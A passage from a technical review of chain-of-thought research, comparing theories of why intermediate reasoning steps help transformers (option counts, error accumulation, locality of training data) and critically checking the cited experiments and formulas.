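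*On Flat versus Hierarchical Classification in Large-Scale Taxonomies* (Babbar, Partalas and colleagues) analyzes the same trade-off for sorting documents, and its bound has no such penalty. The paper compares classifiers that choose among all categories at once with classifiers that work down a tree of categories. One part of the bound measures the classifier's complexity and grows with the sum of $b(b-1)$ over all nodes, where $b$ is the number of branches at each node. For 27 categories, this sum is 702 for a single choice, 78 for the balanced tree, and 702 again for a tree with all its branching at the top.

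The other part is the error on the training data, which the experimenter can measure. It is usually higher for the tree because the tree needs several correct decisions in a row. On a patent collection with 451 categories, the tree's training error was 12 times that of the single choice, and the single choice worked better. On collections from a web directory, with 1,789 to 7,212 categories, the ratio was 1.2 to 2.7, and the tree worked better.

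### Comparing two upper bounds

Nadgir and colleagues calculate the gain from a trace by subtracting the upper bound on its error from the upper bound on the error of direct prediction. The bound on the trace is useful here because the trace's error cannot exceed it. However, the error of direct prediction might be much lower than its bound, and the gain would then shrink or vanish. The comparison is sound if both bounds are too high by the same factor, but the derivation does not ensure this.

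Adding up the steps' error rates slightly overestimates the chance of a wrong final value. Suppose each of three steps in the Boolean tree has a 10% chance of reversing a value by mistake. The sum, called the union bound, is 30%, but the chance of at least one mistake is 27.1%. The chance that the final value is wrong is lower still, at 24.4%, because two mistakes cancel.

In other tasks, early mistakes can have larger effects. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an answer is from the truth, not only whether it is right. It shows that small errors can stay bounded, add up linearly or grow exponentially over the steps, depending on how sensitive each step is to changes in earlier ones. The Boolean tree resembles the linear case, since each step passes on a wrong value without making it worse.

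The formula also uses $D$ examples for each step of the trace, so it includes the benefit of the extra labels. With the same total number of labels, each of three steps would have $D/3$ examples, and the balanced trace would score 15.6 instead of 9 at $d=2$. This is still well below 27, so in the theory the extra labels explain only part of the gain.

### What N counts

Nadgir and colleagues set $N$ to the number of leaves, although the answer is a single bit. If $N$ were 2, the theory would predict that direct prediction always does better than writing out intermediate steps.

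The random groupings of CIFAR-100 offer some justification for applying the formula $27^{2/d}$ to this task. Some leaves equal the root and others are its opposite, so each answer covers many scattered regions, like a class made of unrelated photographs. The number of regions grows with the number of leaves. But scattered classes break the assumption behind the power law, so the formula is a reasonable guess here, not a result of the derivation.

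### The stated scope and the replies to objections

The theory covers only errors in choosing among plausible next steps. Nadgir and colleagues expect it to apply to tasks such as logic, mathematics and programming, where many different inputs lead to a limited set of valid answers.

The Boolean tree is an awkward test of the theory, which does not cover errors caused by incomplete learning. A network that had fully learned the tree would only have to work out the sign of $v \cdot w$, so any errors after the first step would come from not having fully learned the tree.

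In their October paper, Nadgir and colleagues weigh both kinds of error when discussing a model's vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary makes each choice harder, but in their model of reasoning it also lets a network learn the possible paths from a smaller fraction of them. They conclude that an intermediate size is best.

In an appendix to the first paper, Nadgir and colleagues answer likely objections, including that real chain-of-thought doesn't work this way. They reply that a language model does choose each token from a probability distribution, much as a classifier chooses a label. They accept that the theory leaves out details of sampling, architecture and real data, and call it a reasonable first step. They also argue that the analysis still applies to reinforcement learning, as long as the model writes a chain of thought when it is tested.

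They also suggest measuring $d$ by training on different amounts of data and seeing how fast the error falls. They warn that this is hard for real tasks, because researchers usually measure such curves during general pretraining, which doesn't isolate any single task. It would be easy on the Boolean tree, since a program can generate any number of examples. But if the error fell as $D^{-4/d}$, as the loss did for Bahri and colleagues, then reading the curve as $D^{-1/d}$ would give an estimate of $d$ that is four times too small. A true value of 10 would look like 2.5, and the theory would appear to predict the advantage of traces correctly.

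## When the trace is longer than the task needs

In the Boolean tree task, every question has one correct trace, which lists only the nodes on the path to the answer. Language models often write much more, because they check their work or take a roundabout route. To study these longer traces, Nadgir and colleagues built a second version of the task with more levels in the tree, so that several paths lead to each answer.

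### A deeper tree with the same answers

Nadgir and colleagues start from a tree of depth $n$ and degree $m$, which has $N = m^n$ leaves. They then make a new tree with the same degree but $rn$ levels, where $r > 1$. The new tree has $m^{rn}$ leaves, many more than there are answers. They assign each original leaf, such as X5, to about $m^{(r-1)n}$ randomly chosen leaves of the new tree, and choose the last copy or reverse rule on each path so that all of these leaves have the same value as X5.

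The question is still about X5, but the trace now runs through the nodes of the deeper tree. Any path that ends at one of X5's leaves is valid, and the training data represents all valid paths equally.

Nadgir and colleagues also consider duplicating every branch, which doubles the degree and leaves the depth unchanged. In their theory this brings no benefit, because the network still has to distinguish $m$ different options at each step.

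### The predicted best depth

With extra levels, the network needs to make fewer distinctions per step. It has $rn$ steps in which to single out one of $N$ answers. If every step does an equal share of the work, the number of options that really differ at each step, called the effective degree, satisfies

$$m_{\text{eff}}^{\,rn} = N = m^n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m_{\text{eff}} = m^{1/r}.$$

Putting this into the earlier formula for the error of a trace gives

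$$E \propto rn \cdot m^{2/(rd)}.$$

The first factor grows with $r$ because there are more steps, and the second shrinks because each step is easier. Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives $r = \frac{2}{d}\ln m$, and therefore a best depth of

$$n^* = rn = \frac{2}{d}\ln N.$$

At this depth, the effective degree equals $e^{d/2}$, the optimal degree from the previous section. If the original degree is already below that value, extra levels only do harm.

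Suppose $d=2$ and the original tree has three levels of degree 9, so there are 729 answers. The best depth is $\ln 729 \approx 6.6$ levels. With six levels, the effective degree is 3 and the error formula gives $6 \times 3 = 18$, compared with $3 \times 9 = 27$ for the original tree. The table shows the same calculation for other degrees.

| Degree | 3 levels | 6 levels | 12 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
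| 2 | 6 | 8.5 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 17.0 |
| 9 | 27 | 18 | 20.8 |
| 16 | 48 | 24 | 24 |

Doubling the depth pays off above degree 4 in this example, and quadrupling it pays off above about 6.3. In general, a deeper tree has a lower predicted error than the original when

$$m > r^{\,rd/(2(r-1))},$$

and this threshold rises with $r$.

### What the experiment found

Nadgir and colleagues tested this on trees with an original depth of 3. They used the same two-layer network as before, with 50,000 training examples for every tree and 20 repetitions with new rules and data. Extra depth raised the error when the degree was small and lowered it when the degree was large. As predicted, it began to help at a higher degree when $r$ was larger. The error was lowest at intermediate values of $r$.

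The pattern matches the theory, but the random assignment of leaves conflicts with the assumption that every step contributes equally. In the example with degree 9 and six levels, the deeper tree has 531,441 leaves, of which about 729 belong to X5. About 81 of these are below each first-level node, so the network can start with any branch. After three choices, only about one path to X5 remains on average, and the network must pick the one correct branch out of nine at each of the last three steps.

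The effective degrees are therefore closer to 1, 1, 1, 9, 9, 9 than to six 3s. With these degrees, the error formula gives 30, which is worse than the original tree's 27. The deeper tree's error is higher at every degree because it keeps all the hard choices and adds easy ones. By the theory's formula, extra depth should not have helped in this experiment.

Another possible explanation for the gain is that the first step is easier in the deeper tree because the network can begin with the same node every time. In the original tree, the target determines the first node, so the network has to relate the context to different nodes for different targets. Recording which first-level nodes the network writes would show whether it begins with the same one in the deeper tree. To test the effective degree itself, one could spread the redundancy evenly, for example by dividing the nine branches at every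 level into three groups of three interchangeable branches.

Adding levels raised the error on trees of small degree, so even easy steps must add some error. If a step with only one option were free of error, as in the revised formula considered in the previous section, adding levels would always lower the predicted error, and there would be no best depth.

### A cost for every step

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, show the drawback of extra steps with a synthetic task. The model adds up a nested expression such as 5 + (4 + ((2 + 1) + 3)), keeping only the last digit of each sum. It can do one addition per step, which takes four steps here: 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 4 + 6 = 0 and 5 + 0 = 5. It can also do two additions per step, which takes two harder steps: (2 + 1) + 3 = 6 and 5 + (4 + 6) = 5.

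The experimenters trained GPT-2 networks with five to nine layers on expressions with 12 to 80 additions, using traces that did between 1 and 12 additions per step. A control token after the question set the number of additions per step. At test time, they could supply this token or let the network generate it. This design varies the trace length for the same question without needing redundant paths.

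Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of steps grew. For longer expressions, accuracy peaked with more steps and more additions per step. Networks with more layers did best with fewer steps.

In the theory that Wu and colleagues propose, each step can go wrong in two ways. The network can write down the wrong sub-question, meaning the next piece of the expression, or it can give a wrong answer to the right sub-question. For $T$ additions in $N$ steps (here $N$ is the length of the trace, not the number of possible answers), the simplest version of their formula for accuracy is

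$$A(N) = \alpha\left[\left(1-\frac{T}{C}\right)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N.$$

The constant $M$ is the network's capability, roughly the number of additions it can do in one step. $C$ is the largest task difficulty that training covers, and $\alpha$ does not depend on $N$. The first bracket is the chance of writing the right sub-question, and the second is the chance of answering it correctly.

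The best length is

$$N^* = \frac{T}{M}\cdot\frac{Z}{Z+1},$$

where $Z$ is the solution below $-1$ of $Ze^Z = -(1-T/C)/e$. It increases with $T$ and decreases with $M$, as in the experiments.

Without the first bracket, the formula would have no best length. The remaining expression, $(1-T/(NM))^N$, keeps rising with $N$, because splitting the additions more finely reduces the error per step enough to make up for the extra steps. Accumulated wrong sums therefore can't explain why long traces do worse. In the formula, they do worse because each step also adds a risk of miswriting the sub-question, and that risk stays the same however simple the step becomes.

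### Which steps go wrong

Wu and colleagues report accuracies for five trace lengths on expressions with 24 additions. The last column below gives the error per step that would produce each accuracy if all steps were equally likely to fail and failures were independent.

| Steps | Additions per step | Accuracy | Implied error per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 (4 in the last step) | 96% | 0.8% |
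| 6 | 4 | 95% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 3 | 94% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 89% | 1.0% |
| 24 | 1 | 68% | 1.6% |

In the formula, the error per step falls as the steps get smaller, but in these results it hardly changes at first and is highest for single additions, which should be the easiest. Wu and colleagues usually tested 100 questions per setting, so small differences in the table mean little, but a drop from 89% to 68% is too large to be due to chance.

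Wu and colleagues' training measurements suggest a reason. The loss on the tokens that state the sub-question was about three times as high for steps with one addition as for steps with twelve. They treat this loss as constant because the loss on the answers varied far more, by a factor of about 10,000. But the answers in a long trace are so easy that most errors probably come from stating the wrong sub-question rather than from adding incorrectly.

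Wu and colleagues then took a network trained on an equal mix of the five trace lengths and trained it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Within 40 training steps, it favored the five-step trace. That trace was the most accurate of the five but also the shortest, so this result alone can't show that training would avoid traces that are too short.

On expressions with 32 or 64 additions, a six-layer network trained only on traces of the best length for its size outperformed a nine-layer network trained on traces of mixed lengths.

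### Why abler models do best with shorter traces

Wu and colleagues argue that a more capable network can do more additions in one step, so it needs fewer steps and has fewer chances to generate a wrong sub-question. They found the same trend in the Qwen2.5 language models, whose best trace length on competition mathematics fell from 14 steps at 1.5 billion parameters to 4 at 72 billion.

Nadgir and colleagues explain the trend through the intrinsic dimension, $d$. They suggest that a larger model's internal states capture more of the directions in which the inputs vary than a small model's do, which raises the effective value of $d$ and lowers the best depth, $\frac{2}{d}\ln N$. They criticize the rival account for relying on specific assumptions about how error grows with difficulty, but their own formula for the best depth relies just as heavily on the exponent $2/d$, which has weak support.

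Varying the amount of training data could distinguish the two accounts. In Nadgir and colleagues' formula, changing the amount of data multiplies the error of every trace by the same factor, so the best depth stays the same. In Wu and colleagues' formula, the best trace should become shorter if additional training lets the same network do more additions per step.

Both accounts also predict longer traces for larger problems. *Critical Thinking* (2025) examines this with tasks that work like finite automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states. It reports that language models' best reasoning length correlates with the number of moves a problem requires. It also finds different best lengths for tasks with similar accuracy, so a task's error rate alone doesn't determine how long the trace should be.

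### Whether errors accumulate

In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, Wu and colleagues attribute the decline on long traces to accumulated errors. In the simplest form of this idea, every step has the same chance of failing, and a single failure makes the answer wrong.

The effect of a mistake on later steps depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues split the error of a trace into the error on the last question when all earlier steps are correct and the error that comes from arriving at the wrong last question. To compute 7 × 26, for example, a model might work out 7 × 20 = 140 and 7 × 6 = 42, then add them. If it writes 43 for the second product, its last question becomes 140 + 43, which it may answer correctly.

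They prove that this second part can be as large as the measure of error allows, even if the model is always close to the truth on individual questions and makes no error on the correct last question. To rule this out, one has to limit how sharply answers, later questions and the measure of error respond to small changes. Let $\phi$ limit how much an answer changes when its question changes, and let $\delta$ limit how much a new question changes when earlier questions and answers do. If $\phi \ge 1$ or $\delta \le 1$, the worst-case error over $K$ steps grows in proportion to

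$$1 + \phi\delta + (\phi\delta)^2 + \dots + (\phi\delta)^{K-2}.$$

For 11 steps, this sum is about 2 when $\phi\delta = 0.5$, exactly 10 when $\phi\delta = 1$, and about 113 when $\phi\delta = 1.5$. These are limits on the worst case for a fixed number of steps and don't measure how much accumulation occurs in a trained transformer.

The chance of a mistake can also change from step to step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave language models the plan and the knowledge a long task required, so they only had to execute it. Accuracy per step still fell as the number of steps grew, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the context. Larger models were no less prone to this, but letting models reason before they answered reduced it. Errors in such tasks aren't independent, and multiplying a fixed success rate by itself will overestimate accuracy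 on long problems.

In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate error accumulation by testing language models on 400 arithmetic problems of 5 to 15 operations, before and after fine-tuning on long traces from DeepSeek-R1. After fine-tuning on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy dropped by 30%, while its average output grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. Performance gradually recovered as the number of training traces increased.

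Luo and colleagues take this as strong support for accumulation, but the training changed along with the output length. The problems needed no more operations than before. In the examples they examined, the additional text was mostly restated equations and repeated attempts, with similar mistakes each time. The model may have picked up the style of checking before it learned to check, in which case the length would be a symptom rather than the cause of the errors. Comparing long and short outputs from the same fine-tuned model on the same problem would be more informative, as would a control model fine-tuned on 8,000 short traces.

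An older result seems to count against error accumulation. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave models nested expressions of single-digit numbers in which every intermediate result was also a single digit, so only 118 different operations could occur. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama3-8b, got all 118 right, but GPT-4-Turbo could not reliably solve long expressions even with worked examples in the prompt. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models had failed to learn the procedure from the examples, and that accumulating errors were not the problem.

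The test rules out accumulated arithmetic errors but not accumulated errors in choosing what to calculate next, because a model given "5 + 1" on its own doesn't have to find it inside a long expression. On a simpler task, tracking whether a coin is heads up after a series of people flip it or leave it alone, GPT-4-Turbo was perfect up to four steps, and its accuracy fell below 90% only at 31 steps. The model can easily keep its place in this task because the trace can follow the order of the question.

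A more direct test would give a model a correct trace up to some point and measure the error on the next step. If that error were the same at every position, the accumulation of errors over more steps would be enough to explain the decline. If it rose with position even when all the earlier steps were correct, the length of the text would be making the steps harder. If it rose only when the model continued from its own trace, earlier mistakes would be causing later ones.

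## Chaining facts that were never seen together

In the Boolean tree task, every test question is about a leaf that appeared many times in training. Prystawski and colleagues studied questions about two variables that never appear in the same training example. Their explanation is that traces help when related variables appear together in the training data only in small, overlapping groups. Later work on chaining facts builds on this idea.

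Prystawski and colleagues give the everyday example of the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia pages about countries name the capital, and pages about cities describe the climate, but a country's page rarely gives the climate of its capital. A model trained on these pages therefore gets little text that links France directly to an oceanic climate. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can use the links from France to Paris and from Paris to an oceanic climate, which its training data covers well. Prystawski and colleagues call such data local, because things that strongly influence each other tend to appear together.

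### Linking two local estimates

Suppose the training data shows A with B and B with C, but never A with C. If A affects C only through B, the missing relationship follows from the other two:

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A).$$

Suppose A, B and C are each 0 or 1, with B equal to A 90% of the time and C equal to B 80% of the time. If A is 1, C can be 1 either when B is 1 (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) or when B is 0 (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), for a total probability of 0.74. A learner that can't link A to C through B can only use the overall frequency with which C is 1, which is 0.5 if A is 1 half the time.

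The model estimates this sum by sampling traces. In each trace, it writes a value for B and then gives a probability for C, which is 0.8 or 0.2 depending on that value. The average of these probabilities over many traces approaches 0.74.

### The reasoning gap theorem

Prystawski and colleagues prove that linking has an advantage for a chain of variables $Y_1, Y_2, \dots, Y_N$ in which each one depends only on the one before. The training data contains only neighboring pairs. The learner picks the probability distribution $q$ that minimizes

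$$R(q) = H(p,q) + H(u,q),$$

where $H$ is cross-entropy, a measure of how badly $q$ predicts samples from another distribution. The first term rewards matching the training data $p$. The second pulls every prediction towards $u$, which gives all values the same probability.

For neighboring variables, both terms apply, so the best prediction is a mixture of the true probability and an even guess. The training data has no examples of pairs that are further apart, so only the second term applies to them. The best prediction is then $1/k$ for each of the $k$ possible values, whatever the observed variable's value.

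Chaining the neighboring estimates keeps part of the signal. If $\lambda$ is the product of the shares that the individual links keep, the chained estimate is on average

$$\lambda\, p_{\text{true}} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{k}.$$

The chained estimate's squared bias is $(1-\lambda)^2$ times that of the direct estimate, and this difference is called the reasoning gap. Because $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, the chained estimate is closer to the truth unless the truth is $1/k$, in which case both are exact.

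In the example above, suppose each link keeps 80% of the signal, so $\lambda = 0.64$ and the chained estimate is 0.654. This misses the true 0.74 by 0.086, while the direct guess of 0.5 misses by 0.24. The advantage shrinks on long chains, since ten such links would keep only 11% of the signal.

The theorem doesn't mention layers, because it describes the best predictor of any size. More layers would not close this gap.

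The proof depends on some strong assumptions. The second term of $R$ forces the even guess on unseen pairs. Without it, the training data would not constrain those predictions, and a learner could generalize to them correctly. The proof also requires that the probabilities of reaching a given value sum to 1 over all values of the earlier variable. Prystawski and colleagues say they could relax this condition if the learner fell back on each variable's overall frequency instead of an even guess.

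The proof also assumes that each step depends only on the variable just before it. A transformer that has written B still has A in its context, but data made up of pairs never contains A, B and C together. By the theorem's logic, a learner that predicted C from A and B together would be guessing again. A transformer therefore benefits from the chain only if it learns to ignore A once B is available.

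### An experiment with Bayes networks

Prystawski and colleagues tested whether transformers show such a gap. They used Bayes networks, graphs in which each variable's probability depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it. From 100 random networks, each with 100 binary variables and 100 arrows, they selected ten, favoring those with strong relationships between distant variables. If those relationships had been weak, a model could have scored well by giving each variable's overall frequency.

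For each Bayes network, a ten-layer transformer with about 33 million parameters was trained on one million samples. Each sample lists variables and their values in random order, such as "X17=0" followed by "X92=0", and names the last variable at the top as the target. The samples contain no worked solutions.

The samples came in three types:

- Local samples contained a random variable and those within a few links of it, minus about a fifth that the program dropped at random.
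- Wrongly local samples grouped variables according to the graph of a different Bayes network, so variables in the same sample usually had little influence on each other.
- Fully observed samples contained nearly all the variables.

In every case, Prystawski and colleagues held out 25 pairs of strongly related but unconnected variables. If a sample would have contained both members of a pair, they removed one.

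They then measured the probability each trained transformer gave to one member of a held-out pair, the target, given the other. In direct prediction, the transformer produced this probability without intermediate steps. With supplied steps, the program named the variables that link the pair and the transformer filled in their values. With self-chosen steps, the transformer generated both the variables and their values until it reached the target. As a control, the program supplied the same number of irrelevant variables. For all methods with steps, they averaged the final probability over ten traces.

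| Training samples | Squared error of direct prediction on pairs seen together | Self-chosen traces that separate the pair | Did relevant steps help on held-out pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.003 to 0.004 | 70% | Yes |
| Wrongly local | 0.052 to 0.056 | 34% | No |
| Fully observed | 0.013 | 69% | Little or not at all |

A trace separates a pair if its variables together capture all the influence that the observed variable has on the target. The transformers trained on local samples usually generated traces that did this, and the steps they generated worked about as well as the supplied ones. The 30% of traces that didn't separate the pair reduced accuracy only slightly.

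Direct prediction was almost perfect for pairs that appeared together in local samples, so there was almost no room for a trace to improve it. When the samples had the wrong local structure, the transformers never learned reliable links to chain.

In the fully observed case, direct prediction and self-chosen steps did almost equally well. This is harder to explain, because the held-out pairs never appeared together there either and the transformer had seen the variables that link them, so the theorem's reasoning would suggest a gap. One possible reason is that the links were less accurate, as the error of 0.013 suggests. The traces were also longer, with many variables that had little to do with the question.

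Direct predictions on held-out pairs also differed from those of the theorem's learner. Prystawski and colleagues report that transformers tend to fall back on the target's overall frequency for these pairs. This describes the wrongly local case well, since the mean squared distance between the direct estimates and that frequency was 0.022 to 0.029. With local samples, where the gap appeared, the distance was about 0.115, nearly as large as the 0.124 to 0.127 for estimates made with self-chosen steps. The direct estimates from local samples therefore carried some information beyond the overall frequency, but they matched the true probabilities less closely than the chained estimates did.

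### Irrelevant steps and single traces

Irrelevant steps gave no benefit. Their error was very close to that of direct prediction, however many traces Prystawski and colleagues averaged. These steps added tokens, and with them more computation, in exactly the format the transformer knew from training. The improvement must therefore have come from the values of the relevant variables. (Filler tokens have helped on some other tasks, but only irrelevant variables were tried here.)

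Four architectures with 4.5 to 87 million parameters, including one with only three layers, gave very similar results. A fifth, with fewer than 9,000 parameters, failed to learn the distribution at all.

With only one or two traces, the estimates from relevant steps were worse than direct prediction, because each estimate depended on which values the transformer happened to sample. They became better than direct prediction when averaged over more than three traces. This limits what the experiment implies for ordinary use, where a model typically writes one trace. The problem should be smaller in deductions with fixed rules, such as the Boolean tree, where a correct step has only one possible value.

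### How much training direct prediction needs

A transformer can also learn distant relationships directly if its training data contains them. Prystawski and colleagues trained one on complete samples with no pairs held out. Its direct predictions took about 650 million training tokens to match those of a model that trained on local samples for about 200 million tokens and wrote out intermediate steps it chose itself. With more training, direct prediction could do better than the self-chosen steps.

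The threefold difference may overstate the benefit of locality. In the complete samples, the named target always comes after 99 other variables, but in the direct test it comes after just one. Some of the extra training may have gone into handling this unfamiliar format. Shuffled samples of two variables drawn from the whole network would allow a fairer test of direct prediction.

### Joining fragments in the right order

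In the Bayes network experiment, a trace can take detours, listing variables in any order as long as it reaches the target. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (Yin and Wang, 2025) introduces a stricter task called FTCT, for "Fragmented at Training, Chained at Testing".

In FTCT, letters have whole-number values, and fixed rules connect them. For example, B might always be A + 1, and C always B + 2. The training data contains only short pieces of the full chain, mixed with unrelated letters that have random values, as in "A=100, Z=3, B=101, H=1". At test time, the network has to write the whole chain. Both training and test texts can include up to four earlier examples with the same letters in the same order but different values.

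Without an example, three-layer networks almost never wrote the right letters. But when Yin and Wang gave them a correct chain up to some letter, the networks filled in that letter's value almost perfectly. A single example of the full chain raised accuracy sharply, and further examples left it unchanged or even lowered it. The networks had learned what each link did but not which link to use next, probably because the unrelated letters in the training data make the next letter hard to predict.

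The fragments also had to be long enough. Performance was weak when they were shorter than 0.3 times the length of the full chain and nearly perfect at about that ratio, or three letters for a chain of ten. Yin and Wang found the same pattern in GPT-2 models with up to 36 layers and attribute it to the similarity between the test prompts and the training texts. Since the networks handled the values well throughout, the threshold probably comes from the difficulty of following a long, unfamiliar sequence of letters, not from the difficulty of applying the rules.

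On chains of five letters with fragments of up to three, a transformer with two layers and two attention heads per layer got every chain right. One with a single layer and a single head got only 2.2% right, although its values were still correct. Copying the order takes two heads in different layers. One records which letters came just before each comma, and the other uses this record to find the matching place in the earlier example.

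Yin and Wang also checked which earlier values the network uses when it fills in a new one. They randomly replaced one value in the text and tried to read the replacement from the network's internal state with a linear function. On test chains, the function recovered the replacement 74 to 82% of the time for the letter that determines the new value and less than 5% of the time for other letters. The network had largely learned to ignore the rest of the chain, as the reasoning gap theorem assumes.

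FTCT compares prompts with and without examples, so it shows when transformers can join fragments but doesn't measure how much writing out intermediate steps improves on direct prediction.

### Composing skills learned separately

*Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (Yao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison using eight-layer transformers trained on invented facts about 2,000 entities and 200 relations. A single fact has the form "the capital of the United States is Washington", and a two-step question might ask for the mayor of that capital. The training data included all the single facts, but the two-step examples used only 95% of them. The hardest test combined facts from the other 5%, which the models had seen only as single facts.

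A network trained to answer two-step questions directly got none of these combinations right, even after millions of training steps. It did eventually learn new combinations of the facts that had appeared in two-step examples. When the training examples included the intermediate entity, the network learned those combinations almost perfectly within about 4,000 steps and also improved substantially on the hardest test. (The look-up task of Pengmei and colleagues gave a similarly sharp contrast.)

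Yao and colleagues say the pairs of relations in the hardest test are also new. Splitting the facts doesn't guarantee this, because "capital" followed by "mayor" could occur on both sides of the split with different countries. The result is clear evidence that traces help with new combinations of facts, but less clear evidence that they help with new pairs of relations.

Tracing which earlier tokens the second step depended on showed that the network used the intermediate entity it had written and the second relation, and ignored the original entity and the first relation. It could therefore treat the second half of the question much like a question about a single fact.

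The network was largely unaffected when fewer than 20% of the two-step training traces had a wrong final entity. Traces with both entities wrong did much more damage, even at rates of only 5 to 10%.

Unlike the transformers in the Bayes network experiment, these networks had many worked examples of how to join two facts. Other studies suggest that some practice in joining is necessary. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), a model pretrained only on single operations scored 0% on tasks that combined two of them. Reinforcement learning helped only once the pretraining data included a modest share of combined tasks. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a milder problem in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often solved more than 69% of problems that needed one skill, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that needed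 two.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on single operations with reinforcement learning on traces that combine operations, starting from the same trained model. Training on single operations raised accuracy on new combinations by 10 points, to 14.8%, while training on combined operations raised it by 37.8 points, to 42.6%.

Learning the parts is therefore not always enough for a model to chain them. The local samples of Prystawski and colleagues often contain several connected variables, and the fragments in FTCT contain at least one complete link, so both train a network to continue from one item to the next. A model that has seen only isolated operations gets no such training. Zhang and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their theory by assuming a rule that supplies each sub-question. With that rule, a model that has learned only single-digit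 products, multiplication by ten and addition can work out 7 × 26.

### Locality in language models

Researchers usually can't tell which facts appeared together in a large language model's training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids this problem by fine-tuning models on invented facts. Without writing out intermediate steps, Llama 3 8B Instruct failed completely when the two facts behind a question came from separate documents, but it got some questions right when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. This is close to what the locality explanation predicts. However, the failure isn't universal for facts that models learned in pretraining. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without written steps.

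Some of that success could come from facts that did appear together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that a model that has read "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" in the same text may answer a question linking them without knowing the step in between. They remove test questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

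Just, Ko and Jia (2025), in *The Signal is in the Steps*, looked for locality in the long traces that large models write to train smaller ones. They turned solutions to competition problems, and the individual steps in them, into vectors and measured how similar each was to its closest match in the training data. Average similarity was 0.935 for steps and 0.760 for whole solutions. They conclude that models recombine familiar steps. But short texts are easier to match than long ones, and a set of solutions contains far more steps than solutions, so some difference would appear even if models learned nothing from single steps.

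Their training results are better evidence. They scored candidate solutions by how probable each step was for the smaller model, given the question and only a few preceding steps. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the highest-scoring solutions raised its average accuracy to 72.6%, compared with 63.2% when they scored each solution as a whole and 65.1% when they chose solutions at random.

### How this differs from the Boolean tree

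Each training trace in the Boolean tree task covers a whole path, so the network never has to join paths from separate examples. The direct network also trains on the same relationship between context and leaf that it is tested on. Prystawski and colleagues found that intermediate steps were unnecessary for variables that often appeared together, so locality can't explain why traces helped in the Boolean tree task.

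The number of options can't explain the Bayes network result either. Every variable is 0 or 1, so direct prediction is already a two-way choice, and each supplied step adds another. Under the formula Nadgir and colleagues derived for the Boolean tree, replacing one two-way choice with several would increase the error. Their formula excludes errors from not having learned the tree, while in the Bayes network experiment the difficulty comes entirely from the missing relationship.

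In later work closer to the chaining explanation, Nadgir and colleagues trained transformers on as few as one in a hundred billion of the possible paths through a graph. The networks still learned more than 95% of all paths by recombining transitions they had seen.

One could test both explanations on the Boolean tree by cutting the training traces into overlapping fragments. Some examples would give the context and a first-level node, and others would give only a node and a node below it. Direct prediction would have no examples that connect the context to a leaf. If traces helped by the same amount at every degree, chaining would explain the benefit. If the benefit still depended on how evenly the tree branches, the number of options would matter as well.

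## How often the current state is written down

When a network chains two facts through a written intermediate, it can ignore the text before that intermediate. Nadgir and colleagues base their October 2026 paper on this property. They argue that a transformer learns to reason step by step when each new token depends on only a short stretch of recent text, but resorts to recognizing whole patterns when the token depends on a long stretch. In their main experiments, they vary the length of this stretch by changing how often the trace restates the problem in its current form.

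### Traces as paths through short contexts

Suppose the last $c$ tokens of a trace, called the context, determine which tokens may come next. Writing a trace then means moving from one context to the next. With two tokens, a and b, and $c=2$, there are four contexts: aa, ab, ba and bb. If the context is ab and the model writes b, the new context is bb. The trace aabb is therefore the path aa → ab → bb.

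A de Bruijn graph has one point for every context and one edge for every such move. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it has $V^c$ points and $V^{c+1}$ edges. Nadgir and colleagues keep only the edges that lead forward in a fixed order of the contexts, so no trace can visit the same context twice. They mark some contexts as starts and others as answers.

A model can need much less data when many traces share the same edges. Suppose the tokens are the numbers 1 to 20, every trace starts at 1 and ends at 20, and any larger number may follow a smaller one. The options at each step depend only on the last number, so $c=1$. There are 190 edges, one for each pair of numbers, and $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ traces, because each of the 18 numbers between 1 and 20 can be included or left out. A model that learns the 190 edges can produce every trace.

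### Three theorems about edges and paths

Training data covers a trace if it contains every edge of that trace somewhere, even if the whole trace never appears. The first theorem concerns $P_\epsilon$, the average number of randomly chosen training traces needed to cover a share $1-\epsilon$ of all possible traces. If $|E|$ is the number of edges, then

$$P_\epsilon \le \frac{|E|}{\epsilon}.$$

In the example with 20 numbers, at most 3,800 training traces are needed on average to cover 95% of the 262,144.

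The proof is short. Take an edge that lies on a share $p$ of all traces. The chance that it is still missing after $t$ samples is $(1-p)^t$, and while it is missing, it leaves at most a share $p$ of the traces uncovered. Rare edges take longer to turn up but matter for fewer traces, and the two effects cancel exactly:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} p\,(1-p)^t = 1.$$

Each edge therefore adds 1 to the total, however rare it is. Markov's inequality then supplies the division by $\epsilon$.

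The second theorem shows that a graph can have far fewer edges than traces, with the ratio of edges to traces going to zero as the vocabulary grows. With 20 tokens, $c=2$, and one or two starts and answers, a graph can have no more than 4,200 edges but at least 601 million traces.

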